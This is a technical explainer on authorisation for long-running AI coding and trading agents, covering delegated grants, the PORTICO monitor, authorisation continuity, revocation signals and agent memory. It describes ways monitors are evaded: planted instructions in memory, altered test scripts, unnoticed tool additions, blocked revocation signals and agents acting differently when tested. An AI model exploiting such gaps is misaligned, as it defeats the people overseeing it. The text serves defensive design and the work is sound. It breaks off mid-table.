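When an agent delegates work, the helper's grant should meet four conditions. Let $P$ be a grant's permissions, $x$ its expiry time, $d$ the number of further hand-offs it allows and $k$ the key of the agent that may use it. With subscripts for parent and child, the conditions are

$$P_{\text{child}} \subseteq P_{\text{parent}}, \quad x_{\text{child}} \le x_{\text{parent}}, \quad d_{\text{child}} \le d_{\text{parent}} - 1, \quad k_{\text{child}} \ne k_{\text{parent}}$$

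On Monday evening, grant 2 allows the release agent to edit the repository, run tests and push to staging until Thursday at 18:00. The helper that repairs a failing test needs to edit the tests folder and run the tests, perhaps until 23:00. It doesn't need to start helpers of its own. A separate key lets the host distinguish the helper's requests from the release agent's, and somebody stop the helper without stopping the release.

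Every renewal needs the same comparison, made against the parent's current grant. Suppose the helper had permission to edit migrations and asked for more time on Tuesday at 11:00. Its permissions would still be a subset of grant 2, but grant 3, which has replaced it, excludes migrations. When the parent loses a permission, any helpers already running must lose it too.

A helper that inherits its parent's live session barely meets the first two conditions, because its permissions and expiry are the same as the parent's. It fails the other two unless the harness limits hand-offs and gives the helper its own key. Without that key, the repository's host can't tell which agent made a request. Telling the helper to edit only the tests doesn't restrict its permissions, because it can still use the push credential.

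OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, makes delegation an explicit step. The parent's harness sends the authorisation server the parent's token, the scopes the helper needs and, optionally, a token that identifies the helper. The server applies its policy and issues a new token, which can name both the user and the helper.

However, RFC 8693 leaves the new token's scope and lifetime largely to the server's policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the helper gets less than its parent. It also defines the exchange as a single event, so revoking the parent's token later doesn't stop the helper's token from working unless the server has been built to revoke both.

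| | Inherited session | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The harness | The harness and the authorisation server | The parent alone |
| Helper's permissions | Everything in the session | Whatever the server allows | Never more than the parent's |
| Helper's expiry | The same as the parent's | Whatever the server sets | Never later than the parent's |
| Separate identity | No | Yes, if the request identifies the helper | Yes, if a caveat requires the helper's key |
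| Stopping only the helper | Difficult | Possible | Possible if its macaroon has its own revocable caveat |

Macaroons automatically enforce the limits on permissions and expiry, but not the limit on hand-offs, because the helper can copy its token to another program. A caveat that requires a signature from the helper's private key makes the copy useless, but the helper can still make requests on the other program's behalf. The limit on hand-offs therefore controls which agents hold grants, but it can't show whose instructions an agent is following.

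Token exchange gives an organisation a place to apply its policy and keep a log, while macaroons let an agent delegate without waiting for a server. A team could combine them by having the authorisation server issue a macaroon for each new phase and letting agents narrow its permissions within that phase.

### How PORTICO closes a permission

Subset rules don't end a permission when the agent has finished with it. A helper's narrow grant may remain valid for hours after the helper repairs the test. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system built to remove such temporary permissions during a task. PORTICO sits between the language model and the tools as a reference monitor, a program that checks every action before it happens.

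Before the task starts, somebody writes a task contract. PORTICO compiles it into four parts:

- the permissions available at the start;
- rules for extra permissions that the agent may request;
- the events that end those extra permissions;
- prohibitions that no grant can override, such as a ban on pushing code.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry the change through to `serialization.py`. It starts with access to `api.py` and its tests. The contract lets it request access to `serialization.py` and forbids it from reading some packaging notes.

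| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses |
| The agent requests access to `serialization.py` | Issues a grant and adds new handles to the model's next list of options |
| The agent reads and edits the file through the handles | Permits both actions |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles from the list |
| The agent uses an old handle again | Refuses before anything happens |

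A handle is a short label, such as `g0001:r1`, that refers to an entry in PORTICO's own records. The entry ties the handle to one task, resource, kind of access and effect. It also ties it to an epoch, which ends when the grant closes. An action $\alpha$ may run in the current state $s$ only if

$$\text{global}(\alpha) \land \text{phase}(\alpha, s) \land \big(\text{initial}(\alpha, s) \lor \text{live}(\alpha, s)\big)$$

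These terms mean that no overall prohibition applies, that the action fits the current phase, and that it uses either a starting permission or a handle whose grant is still open. PORTICO looks up the handle each time, a check that a plain macaroon lacks, so an old copy has no more authority than the current record gives it.

PORTICO acts on events from trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself, a change of phase in the surrounding workflow or an authenticated decision by a person. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished or needs more time. To regain a closed permission, the agent needs a new grant based on a new event from a trusted source. The file's name may still be in the conversation, but the agent can't open the file without a live handle.

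For the release, a contract could open the push permission after the developer confirms with a passkey and close it after one successful push. Another push would require another confirmation, even if the agent still remembered the branch and the old handle.

### What the PORTICO tests found

The most informative test compares PORTICO with a version that never closes its grants. Both versions start with the same permissions and issue the same extra grants at the same points, so any difference comes from closing the grants. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after the grant for that file should have ended, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. Both versions completed the coding task in all ten runs.

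Santos-Grueiro tested whether old permissions could also lead to harmful changes. In six prepared sequences of actions, a program used a write permission once and tried to use it again after closure. PORTICO carried out none of the forbidden writes, and the version without closure carried out all six. In six further cases, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a malicious instruction after closure. These cases covered file writes, changes to the version-control system and network connections. PORTICO again carried out none of the forbidden actions, and the version without closure carried out all six.

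These samples are small, and the runs aren't independent because the ten rereads include repeats of the same episodes. Santos-Grueiro treats the repeats as reproducibility checks. The design also nearly guarantees the outcome, since one version deletes the handle and the other keeps it. The tests are good evidence that closure works as intended and leaves the earlier steps undisturbed, but they don't measure how often real agents misuse permissions they no longer need.

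Hiding expired options from the model may matter less than refusing them. In another version, the model could still propose a wide range of actions, but PORTICO's checks applied when it tried to carry them out. Neither version executed a forbidden action. The monitor blocked 84 proposals when the model saw the wider range and 67 when it didn't, but on a different set of tasks it blocked 39 with the wider range and 48 with PORTICO.

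Closing permissions can keep an agent from finishing its task. On 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, many of which needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161, while a fixed list of allowed tools completed 180. When PORTICO could never grant extra permissions, it completed 21% of runs. In one set of tests on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed permissions too early or gave the agent no trusted way to renew them, and to models that didn't request a new grant. Such cases would probably be more common over a three-day task, because whoever writes the contract has to foresee more of the work.

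PORTICO's guarantees require complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the monitor. If the agent can reach the repository through a tool that PORTICO doesn't control, closing a handle won't cut off its access. The guarantees also require a catalogue of tools that correctly identifies what each call will touch, which is hard for shell commands. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it refuses it or asks for approval, but it could still misjudge one that looks familiar. If somebody altered the script behind an approved test command, as in the live attacks on coding agents, a catalogue that recorded the command only as "run the tests" would miss the change.

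The experiments processed one request at a time. In a system that processes several at once, the monitor has to check the handle again immediately before the action. Otherwise, an edit it approved just before the handle closed may still go through afterward.

The monitor's record of open grants also has to be stored outside the agent's checkpoints. Otherwise a rollback could reopen Monday's grants and make the old handles work again.

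## When should a change in the agent or its task end an old grant?

A grant should end when the agent or its task changes in a way its approver didn't allow for, even if the agent requests nothing beyond its permissions. PORTICO closes a permission once the agent has finished with it, but an agent can also change during the work. The developer who approved the release on Monday had a particular model, set of tools and stage of work in mind, but by Wednesday the same grant may cover a quite different combination.

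Zhang and Zhang (July 2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use the term "authorisation continuity" for the problem of whether a grant remains valid after the agent or its task changes, and how much authority the agent should then have. The paper offers a formal model with proofs but no experiments.

### How the same grant reaches a different agent

Agents change as they work, partly because they save what they learn. In one of Zhang and Zhang's examples, a user lets a coding agent diagnose a failed test. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, or replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. If the grant is still in force, the changed agent has all the authority the user gave the earlier one.

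They distinguish an agent's competence (what it can work out), its affordances (the actions its tools make possible) and its authority (the effects the surrounding system permits). A better model increases competence and a new deployment tool adds an affordance, but neither alone justifies giving the agent more authority.

The authority that a task requires can also change. The agent needs more network access if the test runner starts reporting to a remote service, and less if a local program replaces an online check. Even with the same model, memory and tools, the release agent needs new authority when it moves from testing to pushing, because it now has to alter a remote branch. A monitor that checks only for changes in the list of tools would miss this.

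Automatically adjusting an agent's permissions to match its needs would be convenient but unsafe. Those needs depend on the agent's plan, so an attacker who plants an instruction in its memory can change what it appears to need.

### The transition envelope and the effect ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant fixes three things when the user issues it:

- The effect ceiling, $B$, is the set of all effects that the agent may ever have under the grant. An effect combines a type of action with a resource, such as an update to the staging branch.
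- The initial active authority, $P_0$, is the part of the ceiling that the agent can use at the start.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

A monitor outside the agent checks every action that could have a protected effect. During the task, the system can propose a new active authority, $P_t^{\text{prop}}$. It can always reduce the agent's authority, but any other change requires evidence of a kind that the grant specifies, such as a passed test. In either case, the monitor keeps only what lies within the ceiling:

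$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Only a new grant from the user can replace $B$. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (September 2026) has a similar rule for agent skills, under which expanding the policy later can't raise an existing grant's ceiling.

The monitor enforces the envelope separately from the ceiling. If the system proposes authority above the ceiling after a change within the envelope, the monitor trims the proposal and work continues. If the monitor observes a change outside the envelope, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling.

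Evidence can increase the active authority, but only up to the ceiling. Suppose the release team made the push permission active as soon as the tests passed. The agent can edit the tests, so the team would have to assume that an attacker could mislead it into making them pass and so obtain the push permission. If the rule required the developer's passkey instead, the agent couldn't produce the evidence itself and couldn't push until she confirmed it. Similarly, if a scheme gives an agent more autonomy as it builds up a good record, and the agent can produce that record itself, the scheme guarantees only the limits of its most permissive stage.

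If the team recorded the reviewer's Tuesday decision only as a reduction in active authority under grant 2, migrations would still be within that grant's ceiling, and new evidence could make them available again. OAuth has a similar problem when a narrower access token leaves the refresh token unchanged. To make the decision last, the team has to revoke grant 2 and issue grant 3 with a lower ceiling.

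### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes in the agent can't take its effects beyond what users have approved, provided that four assumptions hold. For an action $a$ in state $S_t$, let $\text{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the monitor believes the action requests, and let $\text{Eff}(S_t, a)$ be the effects it actually has. The assumptions are:

- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
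- An action never has an effect that is missing from its verified request, so $\text{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a)$.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

The theorem states that every protected effect then belongs to at least one user-issued ceiling. For an action that the monitor admits under a grant with ceiling $B$, the proof is a single chain:

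$$\text{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

By assumption, an action's actual effects lie within its request, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. The monitor admits an action only after checking that its request lies within the active authority. Since every protected effect passes through the monitor, all protected effects lie within the ceiling.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs. An appendix derives the assumption about ceilings from the more concrete rules that the monitor trims active authority to the ceiling and that a helper never receives more authority than its parent has. The monitor must also attribute each action to a single grant, so that two narrow grants can't together justify an action that neither allows.

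The assumption about requests is the hardest to satisfy, and Zhang and Zhang give a counterexample that shows what happens without it. A grant lets an agent edit source code and run tests, and the agent has no network tool. The harness then loads a configuration that adds one, without notifying the monitor. The agent runs the tests, which now send their output to an outside server. The monitor receives an ordinary request to run tests and correctly applies its rules to outdated information. Running the tests $k$ times produces $k$ effects outside the ceiling. The live attacks on coding agents, which altered scripts and libraries behind approved commands, exploited the same kind of gap.

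Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user. A push of sabotaged code to the staging branch is below grant 3's ceiling, just like the push the developer wants. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks, because an agent with separate permissions to read a secret and to send a message could combine them to disclose the secret.

The proof doesn't use the transition envelope, so it would also hold for a system that never suspended a grant. It supports the ceiling but provides no evidence that suspending grants makes agents safer.

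### Six classes of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that a monitor should look for into six classes. The examples below apply them to the release.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state: the model, instructions, skills, memory or harness | The harness switches to another model | Examine the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
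| Capability: tools, services or credentials | The test runner gains network access | Recalculate the active authority, then reduce it or request a specific new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to repair a test | Give the helper less authority, limited to its part of the task |
| Task or phase | Work moves from testing to pushing | Use separate permissions for each phase, with an explicit check between them |
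| Trust context: outside content that starts to guide the agent | The agent saves advice from a bug report in its memory | Record where the content came from, limit what the agent can save, and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement: the sandbox, logs or approval rules | An update turns off the sandbox | Stop, and allow such changes only through a route outside the agent's control |

The classes overlap. For example, the advice saved from a bug report belongs under both control state and trust context, because it is outside content that now influences later decisions. None of the changes ends a grant automatically, since the response depends on the grant's envelope and ceiling. A change in enforcement calls for the strictest response because it can undermine the monitor, which the theorem depends on.

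### A new model provider on Wednesday

Suppose the model's provider has an outage on Wednesday at 10:00, and the team switches the harness to another company's model. The code, tools and task stay the same. Grant 3's envelope allows changes to the agent's plan, new notes about the release, and moves between editing, testing and pushing. At 10:05, the new model requests a push to staging.

| Check | Result |
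|---|---|
| Is the push within the active authority and the ceiling? | Yes, because grant 3 permits pushes to staging |
| Does the envelope allow every change since grant 3? | No, because it doesn't list a change of provider |
| What does the monitor do? | It suspends grant 3 and refuses the push |

The suspension is reasonable because the ceiling permits harmful pushes as well as useful ones. The developer may have seen the first model ignore instructions hidden in bug reports, but she hasn't seen the second do so. After testing the new model, she could issue grant 4 with the same permissions.

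Switching back to the first provider wouldn't restore grant 3, because the monitor checks every change since the grant, including the original switch. This history should be stored outside the session, like the record of the latest grant. The team could have avoided the interruption by naming a second approved provider in the envelope beforehand.

This check works only if the monitor can detect the switch. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a provider may change a model without telling its customers. If the model's name stayed the same, grant 3 would remain in force for a model that nobody on the team had tested.

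### Evidence that no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) starts from the evidence that justified the agent's authority. "Assurance" here means support for claims about how well the system works, not how strongly a user confirmed a grant.

Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. Valid evidence is, for instance, authentic and up to date. Applicable evidence fits the current agent and its circumstances. If $E_t$ is all the evidence available at time $t$ and $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is

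$$E_t^* = \{\, e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e,X_t) \,\}$$

This evidence supports claims such as "the agent executes orders reliably." A policy determines which permissions those claims justify, up to a ceiling the user has set. The system raises an epoch whenever the resulting permissions change.

In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent learns from practice trades and updates its memory, its routing rules and a skill for placing orders. This turns version 17 of its harness into version 18. An evaluation of version 17 is still a genuine record of how that version performed, but it may not describe version 18. The system can respond in three ways, or combine them:

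- restrict the agent to practice, recommendations or actions that a person approves, until new tests are available;
- keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies;
- keep the earlier permissions if the evidence explicitly covers this kind of change and the policy accepts it.

Test results can stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. If somebody tested a trading agent only in calm markets, the results may not justify letting it trade alone in a crisis.

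Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project and tested it with a simulated broker.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| A less-tested model replaced the original | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading; its authority returned when the market did |
| The same market change, under a more risk-tolerant policy | The order limit was $5,000 and the agent kept live trading |
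| The colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
| The agent's authority shrank after it had received approval for an action | The system rejected the action before it reached the broker |

These results come from 48 scenario tests. Shajari, who has patents pending in this area, developed both the system and the tests, and says the tests aren't independent validation. Each change was fed directly to the system, so the tests don't measure whether it would notice changes on its own. They included replacing one model with another, but not an agent that learns as it works. The results show that the prototype follows its rules in prepared cases, but they don't show that those rules make trading safer.

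### What each approach requires for authority to continue

The two approaches differ when the agent changes provider. Suppose the team permits pushes because an evaluation found that the first model ignores instructions hidden in bug reports. Under Shajari's approach, that evaluation doesn't apply to the second model, so the agent could lose the push permission but keep editing and testing. If the team had already evaluated both models, the agent could keep all its permissions without anyone asking the developer. Under Zhang and Zhang's approach, the monitor would suspend the whole grant in both cases unless the envelope allowed the switch.

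| | Transition envelope | Applicable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold for authority to continue | The grant's list covers every change since the user issued it | Current evidence supports the claims that the policy requires |
| What happens when this fails | The monitor suspends the whole grant | The system recalculates the permissions, and may remove only some |
| How authority returns | Somebody has to intervene | New or newly applicable evidence can restore it, up to the ceiling |
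| A change in outside conditions, such as a market crisis | Not among the six classes | Can reduce authority |

Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier design and doesn't claim the fixed ceiling as new. An envelope is easier to check because the monitor only compares each change with a list. It also preserves the user's right to decide whether to trust a different agent. Relying on applicable evidence causes fewer unnecessary stops, but somebody must correctly record which permissions depend on which tests and assumptions. If that record omits a dependency, an old permission may continue when it should end.

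Evidence can also be valid and applicable but still misleading. Shajari notes that an agent that can tell a test from real work might behave differently in each. An attacker could also create signs of trouble that repeatedly reduce the agent's authority and cancel its pending work.

A team could use both approaches. For the release, the envelope could allow a change of provider only if a current evaluation covers the new model. The developer would set this rule in advance, and the evidence would determine whether the new model meets it.

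### How strict the envelope should be

A strict envelope would often interrupt the release. The agent writes notes throughout the task, so if every new note suspended the grant, the developer might have to renew it several times an hour. But if the envelope allowed all notes, a malicious instruction from a bug report could enter the agent's memory and influence a push on Wednesday. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off between broad grants, which can hide a change in scope, and repeated requests, which interrupt the user.

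Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether the changed part can influence a protected action. Text that the agent saves and uses in later plans matters, while text it reads for one answer may not. The release team could therefore allow notes based on the developer's own messages and require a review of notes based on bug reports. To do this, the team would have to track where each note came from, which is difficult when a model summarises several sources together.

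Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. A new software library and an edit to a configuration file may both be on the list, but together open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main unsolved problem in their model. They recommend that, before each action, the monitor also estimate everything the agent could now do. An exact calculation is impossible in general because the agent can run arbitrary programs, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes stop legitimate work.

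They haven't measured how often any of this happens. They propose experiments that would change an agent in controlled ways and record how often old grants persist, the agent exceeds its original permissions, harmless changes suspend a grant, and users have to approve again.

### When one agent becomes two

An agent that can modify itself may also produce several successors, each of which stays within the original limits. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend at most 100 units. It creates two improved versions of itself, and the envelope allows both changes. If each version inherits the grant, together they can spend 200 units.

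Zhang and Zhang leave this problem open. Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside the agents that divides the unspent allowance among the successors and retires the original agent in the same indivisible step. If somebody restores an earlier version, the ledger treats it as a new agent that needs its own authorisation, and doesn't return what the old one spent. They prove that the total stays within the original limit if the ledger is reliable and every protected action passes through it. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases, which they ran through two interfaces. The cases test the ledger's rules, but don't show whether a real platform could identify every copy of an agent.

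## How does a withdrawn permission reach an agent that is already working?

A withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches every program that can still act on the old permission. When the reviewer withdrew permission to edit migrations at 10:00 on Tuesday, the release agent was mid-task, and several programs held copies of Monday's permission.

### Where Monday's permission survives

| Place | What may remain at 10:00 on Tuesday | What stops it |
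|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens | An access token that covers migrations | Expiry, or a fresh check by the repository's host |
| Queued actions | A migration edit that the harness approved at 09:55 | Another check when the edit leaves the queue |
| Sub-agents | A helper's own token, derived from grant 2 | A withdrawal that follows the delegation to the helper |
| The agent's memory | A note that the agent may edit migrations | Enforcement that doesn't rely on the note |
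| Open connections | A connection that the host authorised on Monday | The host closes it, or checks every request |

Stopping the agent doesn't clear all of these. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but none covers the queue, and a remote worker then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

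Released software has had this problem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws that three agent products have since fixed. In one, the agent OpenClaw ran a queued action even though somebody had tightened the policy after approving the action.

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing a permission in two steps. A central ledger first raises the epoch, so that nobody can issue new authority under the old one. Each outside service then installs a fence, a point after which it refuses any action that depends on the old epoch. The services must also account for the actions they accepted before their fences and for messages still travelling between them. If any of this evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

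In the paper's tests, a late action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only raised the epoch. It was blocked in four runs with fences, including one after a restart. The tests involved no real outside services. A service that offers no fence, expiry, status query or final receipt can't supply the evidence this method needs.

### The arithmetic of short-lived tokens

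The simplest way to limit a cached token is to make it expire soon. If a task lasts for time $T$ and each token for time $L$, the agent needs about

$$N = \frac{T}{L}$$

refreshes, and a withdrawn permission can keep working for up to $L$. For a task of 72 hours, this gives:

| Token lifetime | Refreshes | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 72 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
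| 5 minutes | About 864 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The averages assume that a withdrawal is equally likely at any moment. Since $N \times L$ always equals $T$, cutting the exposure to a twelfth takes twelve times as many refreshes.

These limits hold only if the authorisation server has a record of the withdrawal. Suppose the reviewer's decision exists only in the code-review system. If the 72 hours began on Monday at 09:00, 47 of them remain after the decision, and the server will issue another 564 five-minute tokens that all permit edits to migrations. The agent can therefore keep editing migrations until the task ends. Shorter token lifetimes make no difference, because each refresh grants whatever permissions the server has on record.

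### Asking before each action

With token introspection, a service checks with the authorisation server that a token is still valid before acting on it. A withdrawal then takes effect at the agent's next action, provided the server has recorded it. Each action requires a query, so at one action every ten seconds, 72 hours of work would require 25,920 queries, and the agent would wait for each one.

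For delegated tokens, the service could check every grant back to the original. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that this lets an owner withdraw any branch of the delegations, but the delay grows with the length of the chain.

Services often store an answer for a few seconds to reduce the delay, which again lets a withdrawn permission work for a short time. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long this lasted in a program that carries out agents' requests in cloud systems. The program fetched the current epoch every five seconds and kept each answer for up to five seconds. After a withdrawal, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing every request. Fetching the epoch every five seconds would take 51,840 queries over 72 hours, but one query could serve all the agents using the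 program.

### Pushed signals

The authorisation server can announce the change without waiting for a query. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is a standard for sending signed security events from one system, the transmitter, to others, the receivers. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about access. In *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) say that receivers can use these events to reduce the access of "human or robotic users".

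CAEP's token-claims-change event fits the reviewer's decision better than its session-revoked event, which is too broad because it would end the agent's whole session. The token-claims-change event reports a change in a token's contents, such as its list of scopes.

The OpenID Foundation approved the final versions of both standards in September 2025. A further document, meant to make different companies' products work together, isn't final. The working group decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

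A delivered signal may still have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, distinguish six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The transmitter queues a signal.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning a program that controls access to a tool, starts to refuse the old permission.
6. No forbidden action takes effect.

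The researchers built a system with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and sent CAEP signals from Keycloak, a widely used identity server. They then blocked the network path between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every signal, so the withdrawal looked complete from Keycloak's side. Its four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on separately installed machines. When the researchers restored the path, all eight gateways refused every call.

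Just under half of the calls succeeded. That proportion follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often such faults occur.

They also let an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini choose its own actions. When the gateways enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further calls across all runs, and the gateways refused every one. With the fault, it made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes. The difference arises partly because an agent may stop trying after a refusal. The agent completed only 4 of 60 task runs correctly, so these figures reflect what it attempted more than useful work.

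Liu and colleagues conclude that a withdrawal is complete only when every known gateway confirms it and independent records show no forbidden effects during a stated period. A second way to deliver signals may not help. SSF also lets receivers collect signals themselves, but Keycloak treats a signal as delivered once a receiver has acknowledged it and doesn't offer it again.

### When the answer doesn't arrive

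The methods behave differently when the network fails:

| Method | Longest exposure if everything works | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | The agent loses access within 5 minutes |
| Introspection before each action | The gap between the check and the action | The service has to choose whether to refuse |
| Pushed signals | The time to deliver and apply the signal | The old permission continues |

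Pushed signals are weakest against blocking, because a receiver can't distinguish a broken connection from a period with no signals. An attacker who wants to keep the migration permission only has to block the signal that withdraws it. Combining signals with five-minute tokens solves most of this problem. The signal usually arrives before the token expires, and if it doesn't, the token still expires within five minutes.

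If an agent stops whenever the service can't confirm a permission, an outage can halt the release, but if it continues, it may use a permission that has been withdrawn. The policy should depend on the action. The release agent could keep running tests for fifteen minutes on the last confirmed answer, since a mistaken test run is easy to undo, but a push or a migration should wait until the service confirms the permission. The program in *Sovereign Execution Broker* applies the stricter rule to every action. In 1,000 simulated outages, it always refused requests once its stored answer had expired.

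Stopping on failure only helps when the failure is visible. An authorisation server that never received the reviewer's decision to withdraw a permission still replies promptly, but it wrongly reports the permission as valid.

### A separate record of approved work

McGuinness's proposal addresses that case. A separate service would record the approved work, which he calls a mission, including its purpose, who approved it, which agents have inherited it and what would end it. The harness would keep only a reference to this record in its session. When it resumed, it would check with the service whether the mission was still active and whether the next step was within the mission's limits. If either check failed, the harness would cancel queued work and interrupt sub-agents, but keep the session so that the work could continue after a new approval.

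Checking the record only when an agent resumes would have had no effect on Tuesday at 10:00, because the agent was already running. McGuinness therefore also wants programs to check the record before they refresh a token, start a sub-agent, release queued work or do anything irreversible.

This would take a lot of work to build. The harness, the authorisation server, the queue and the services behind the tools would all have to check the new record, which would have to be available whenever they needed it. Somebody would have to state the purpose and limits of each task clearly enough for a program to check them. The team would also have to connect the code-review system to the record, or the reviewer's decision would not reach it, just as it did not reach the authorisation server. Narrowing a permission is harder to handle than ending it, because some of the queued work remains valid.

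McGuinness describes this service as a layer that agent systems lack and reports no deployment of it. The nearest design he discusses is AAuth, a proposed protocol in which a server acting for the user approves the mission and takes part whenever the agent needs new credentials. He considers AAuth's record of the mission narrower than the one he wants.

### Withdrawals that pass down a chain of agents

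Cascading revocation withdraws a permission along with everything that agents have derived from it, which can remove too much. Suppose the release agent allowed a helper to edit migrations, and the database administrator had separately given the helper the same permission for maintenance work. If the release agent's permission is withdrawn, the helper should still be able to edit migrations for maintenance.

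*VERA* (2026) therefore withdraws a particular delegation instead of a whole agent, and an agent with another valid source of permission stays active. Simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If the administrator and the release agent lose the permission at once, checking each loss separately would make it seem that the helper still had the other source. Zhu and Wang add that a helper with a surviving source must explicitly move its work to that source. Otherwise it could finish a migration for the release under the administrator's authority.

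None of this works unless the system records who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions isn't enough. Monday's list includes the helper's permission to edit migrations whether or not the administrator also granted it. After the release agent loses its permission, the helper may continue if it has the administrator's grant, but should stop if it doesn't.

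They prove how much such a list can hide. Take a chain of $N$ agents, in which the owner gives a permission to the first and each agent passes it to the next. The owner or any agent may also have granted the permission directly to somebody further down the chain. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible shortcuts of this kind, and none of them changes who currently has the permission or who can pass it to whom. Each combination of shortcuts, however, requires a different decision after some future withdrawal. The same current permissions can therefore conceal at least

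$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different histories. Five agents give 1,024, and it takes 10 bits to tell them apart. A database can easily store that much, but it has to store the grants themselves and not just their present result.

The withdrawal rule also affects access that the agent has granted to others. Under one rule that Choi and colleagues analyse, the system removes only the named grant, and any grants that the affected agent made to others stop working but stay on record. If the reviewer restored the release agent's access to migrations on Thursday, the helper's access would return too, without anyone deciding that it should. Under the cascading rule, the system deletes the dependent grants, so the helper would need a new one.

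### Why the agent's memory can't be the authority record

An agent on a long task regularly summarises its conversation to save space. A good summary on Monday would probably include the helper's permission to edit migrations but omit the administrator's duplicate grant, which is irrelevant until Tuesday.

Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. A model passed only if it answered both correctly.

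| What the models received | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A 256-token extract of events, four models | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
| The extract and a trusted answer from the permission record, same models | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| A 256-token extract, GPT-5.6 | 0 of 32 |
| The full history, GPT-5.6 | 30 of 32 |

For GPT-5.6, the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have got both answers right by reasoning from them. The trusted answers show that models follow a decision they are given, but not that they could have worked it out themselves.

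In a fairer test of memory, two models kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens and updated them as events arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly with its notes and 94 with the exact record. Gemma's scores were 61 and 88. The exact record always fitted within the limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. Some notes omitted a grant that another depended on. In other cases, the notes passed the researchers' checks but the model still gave the wrong answer.

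An agent's memory can also keep withdrawn information. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then had agents make a decision based on what the systems returned. Two configurations, one of them mem0 with its normal filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the models to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the returned text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out records marked as revoked reduced it to zero.

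That filter works only if the old policy is marked correctly. In tests where the change arrived as ordinary text, one of the five systems marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, another in six, and the other three in none. A code reviewer's comment is also ordinary text, so a memory system could easily miss it.

The permission record therefore has to be outside the agent, and the program that enforces it must not depend on the agent's answer. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of using such a record, with 128 runs each. The model attempted eight forbidden actions under each method. All eight took effect when the system let the model's decision stand, but none did when the system checked each action against the record.

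### Checking permission when an effect becomes permanent

Even with a correct record, a short gap remains between the last check and the action, as it did with the signed chain of grants:

| Time on Tuesday | Event |
|---|---|
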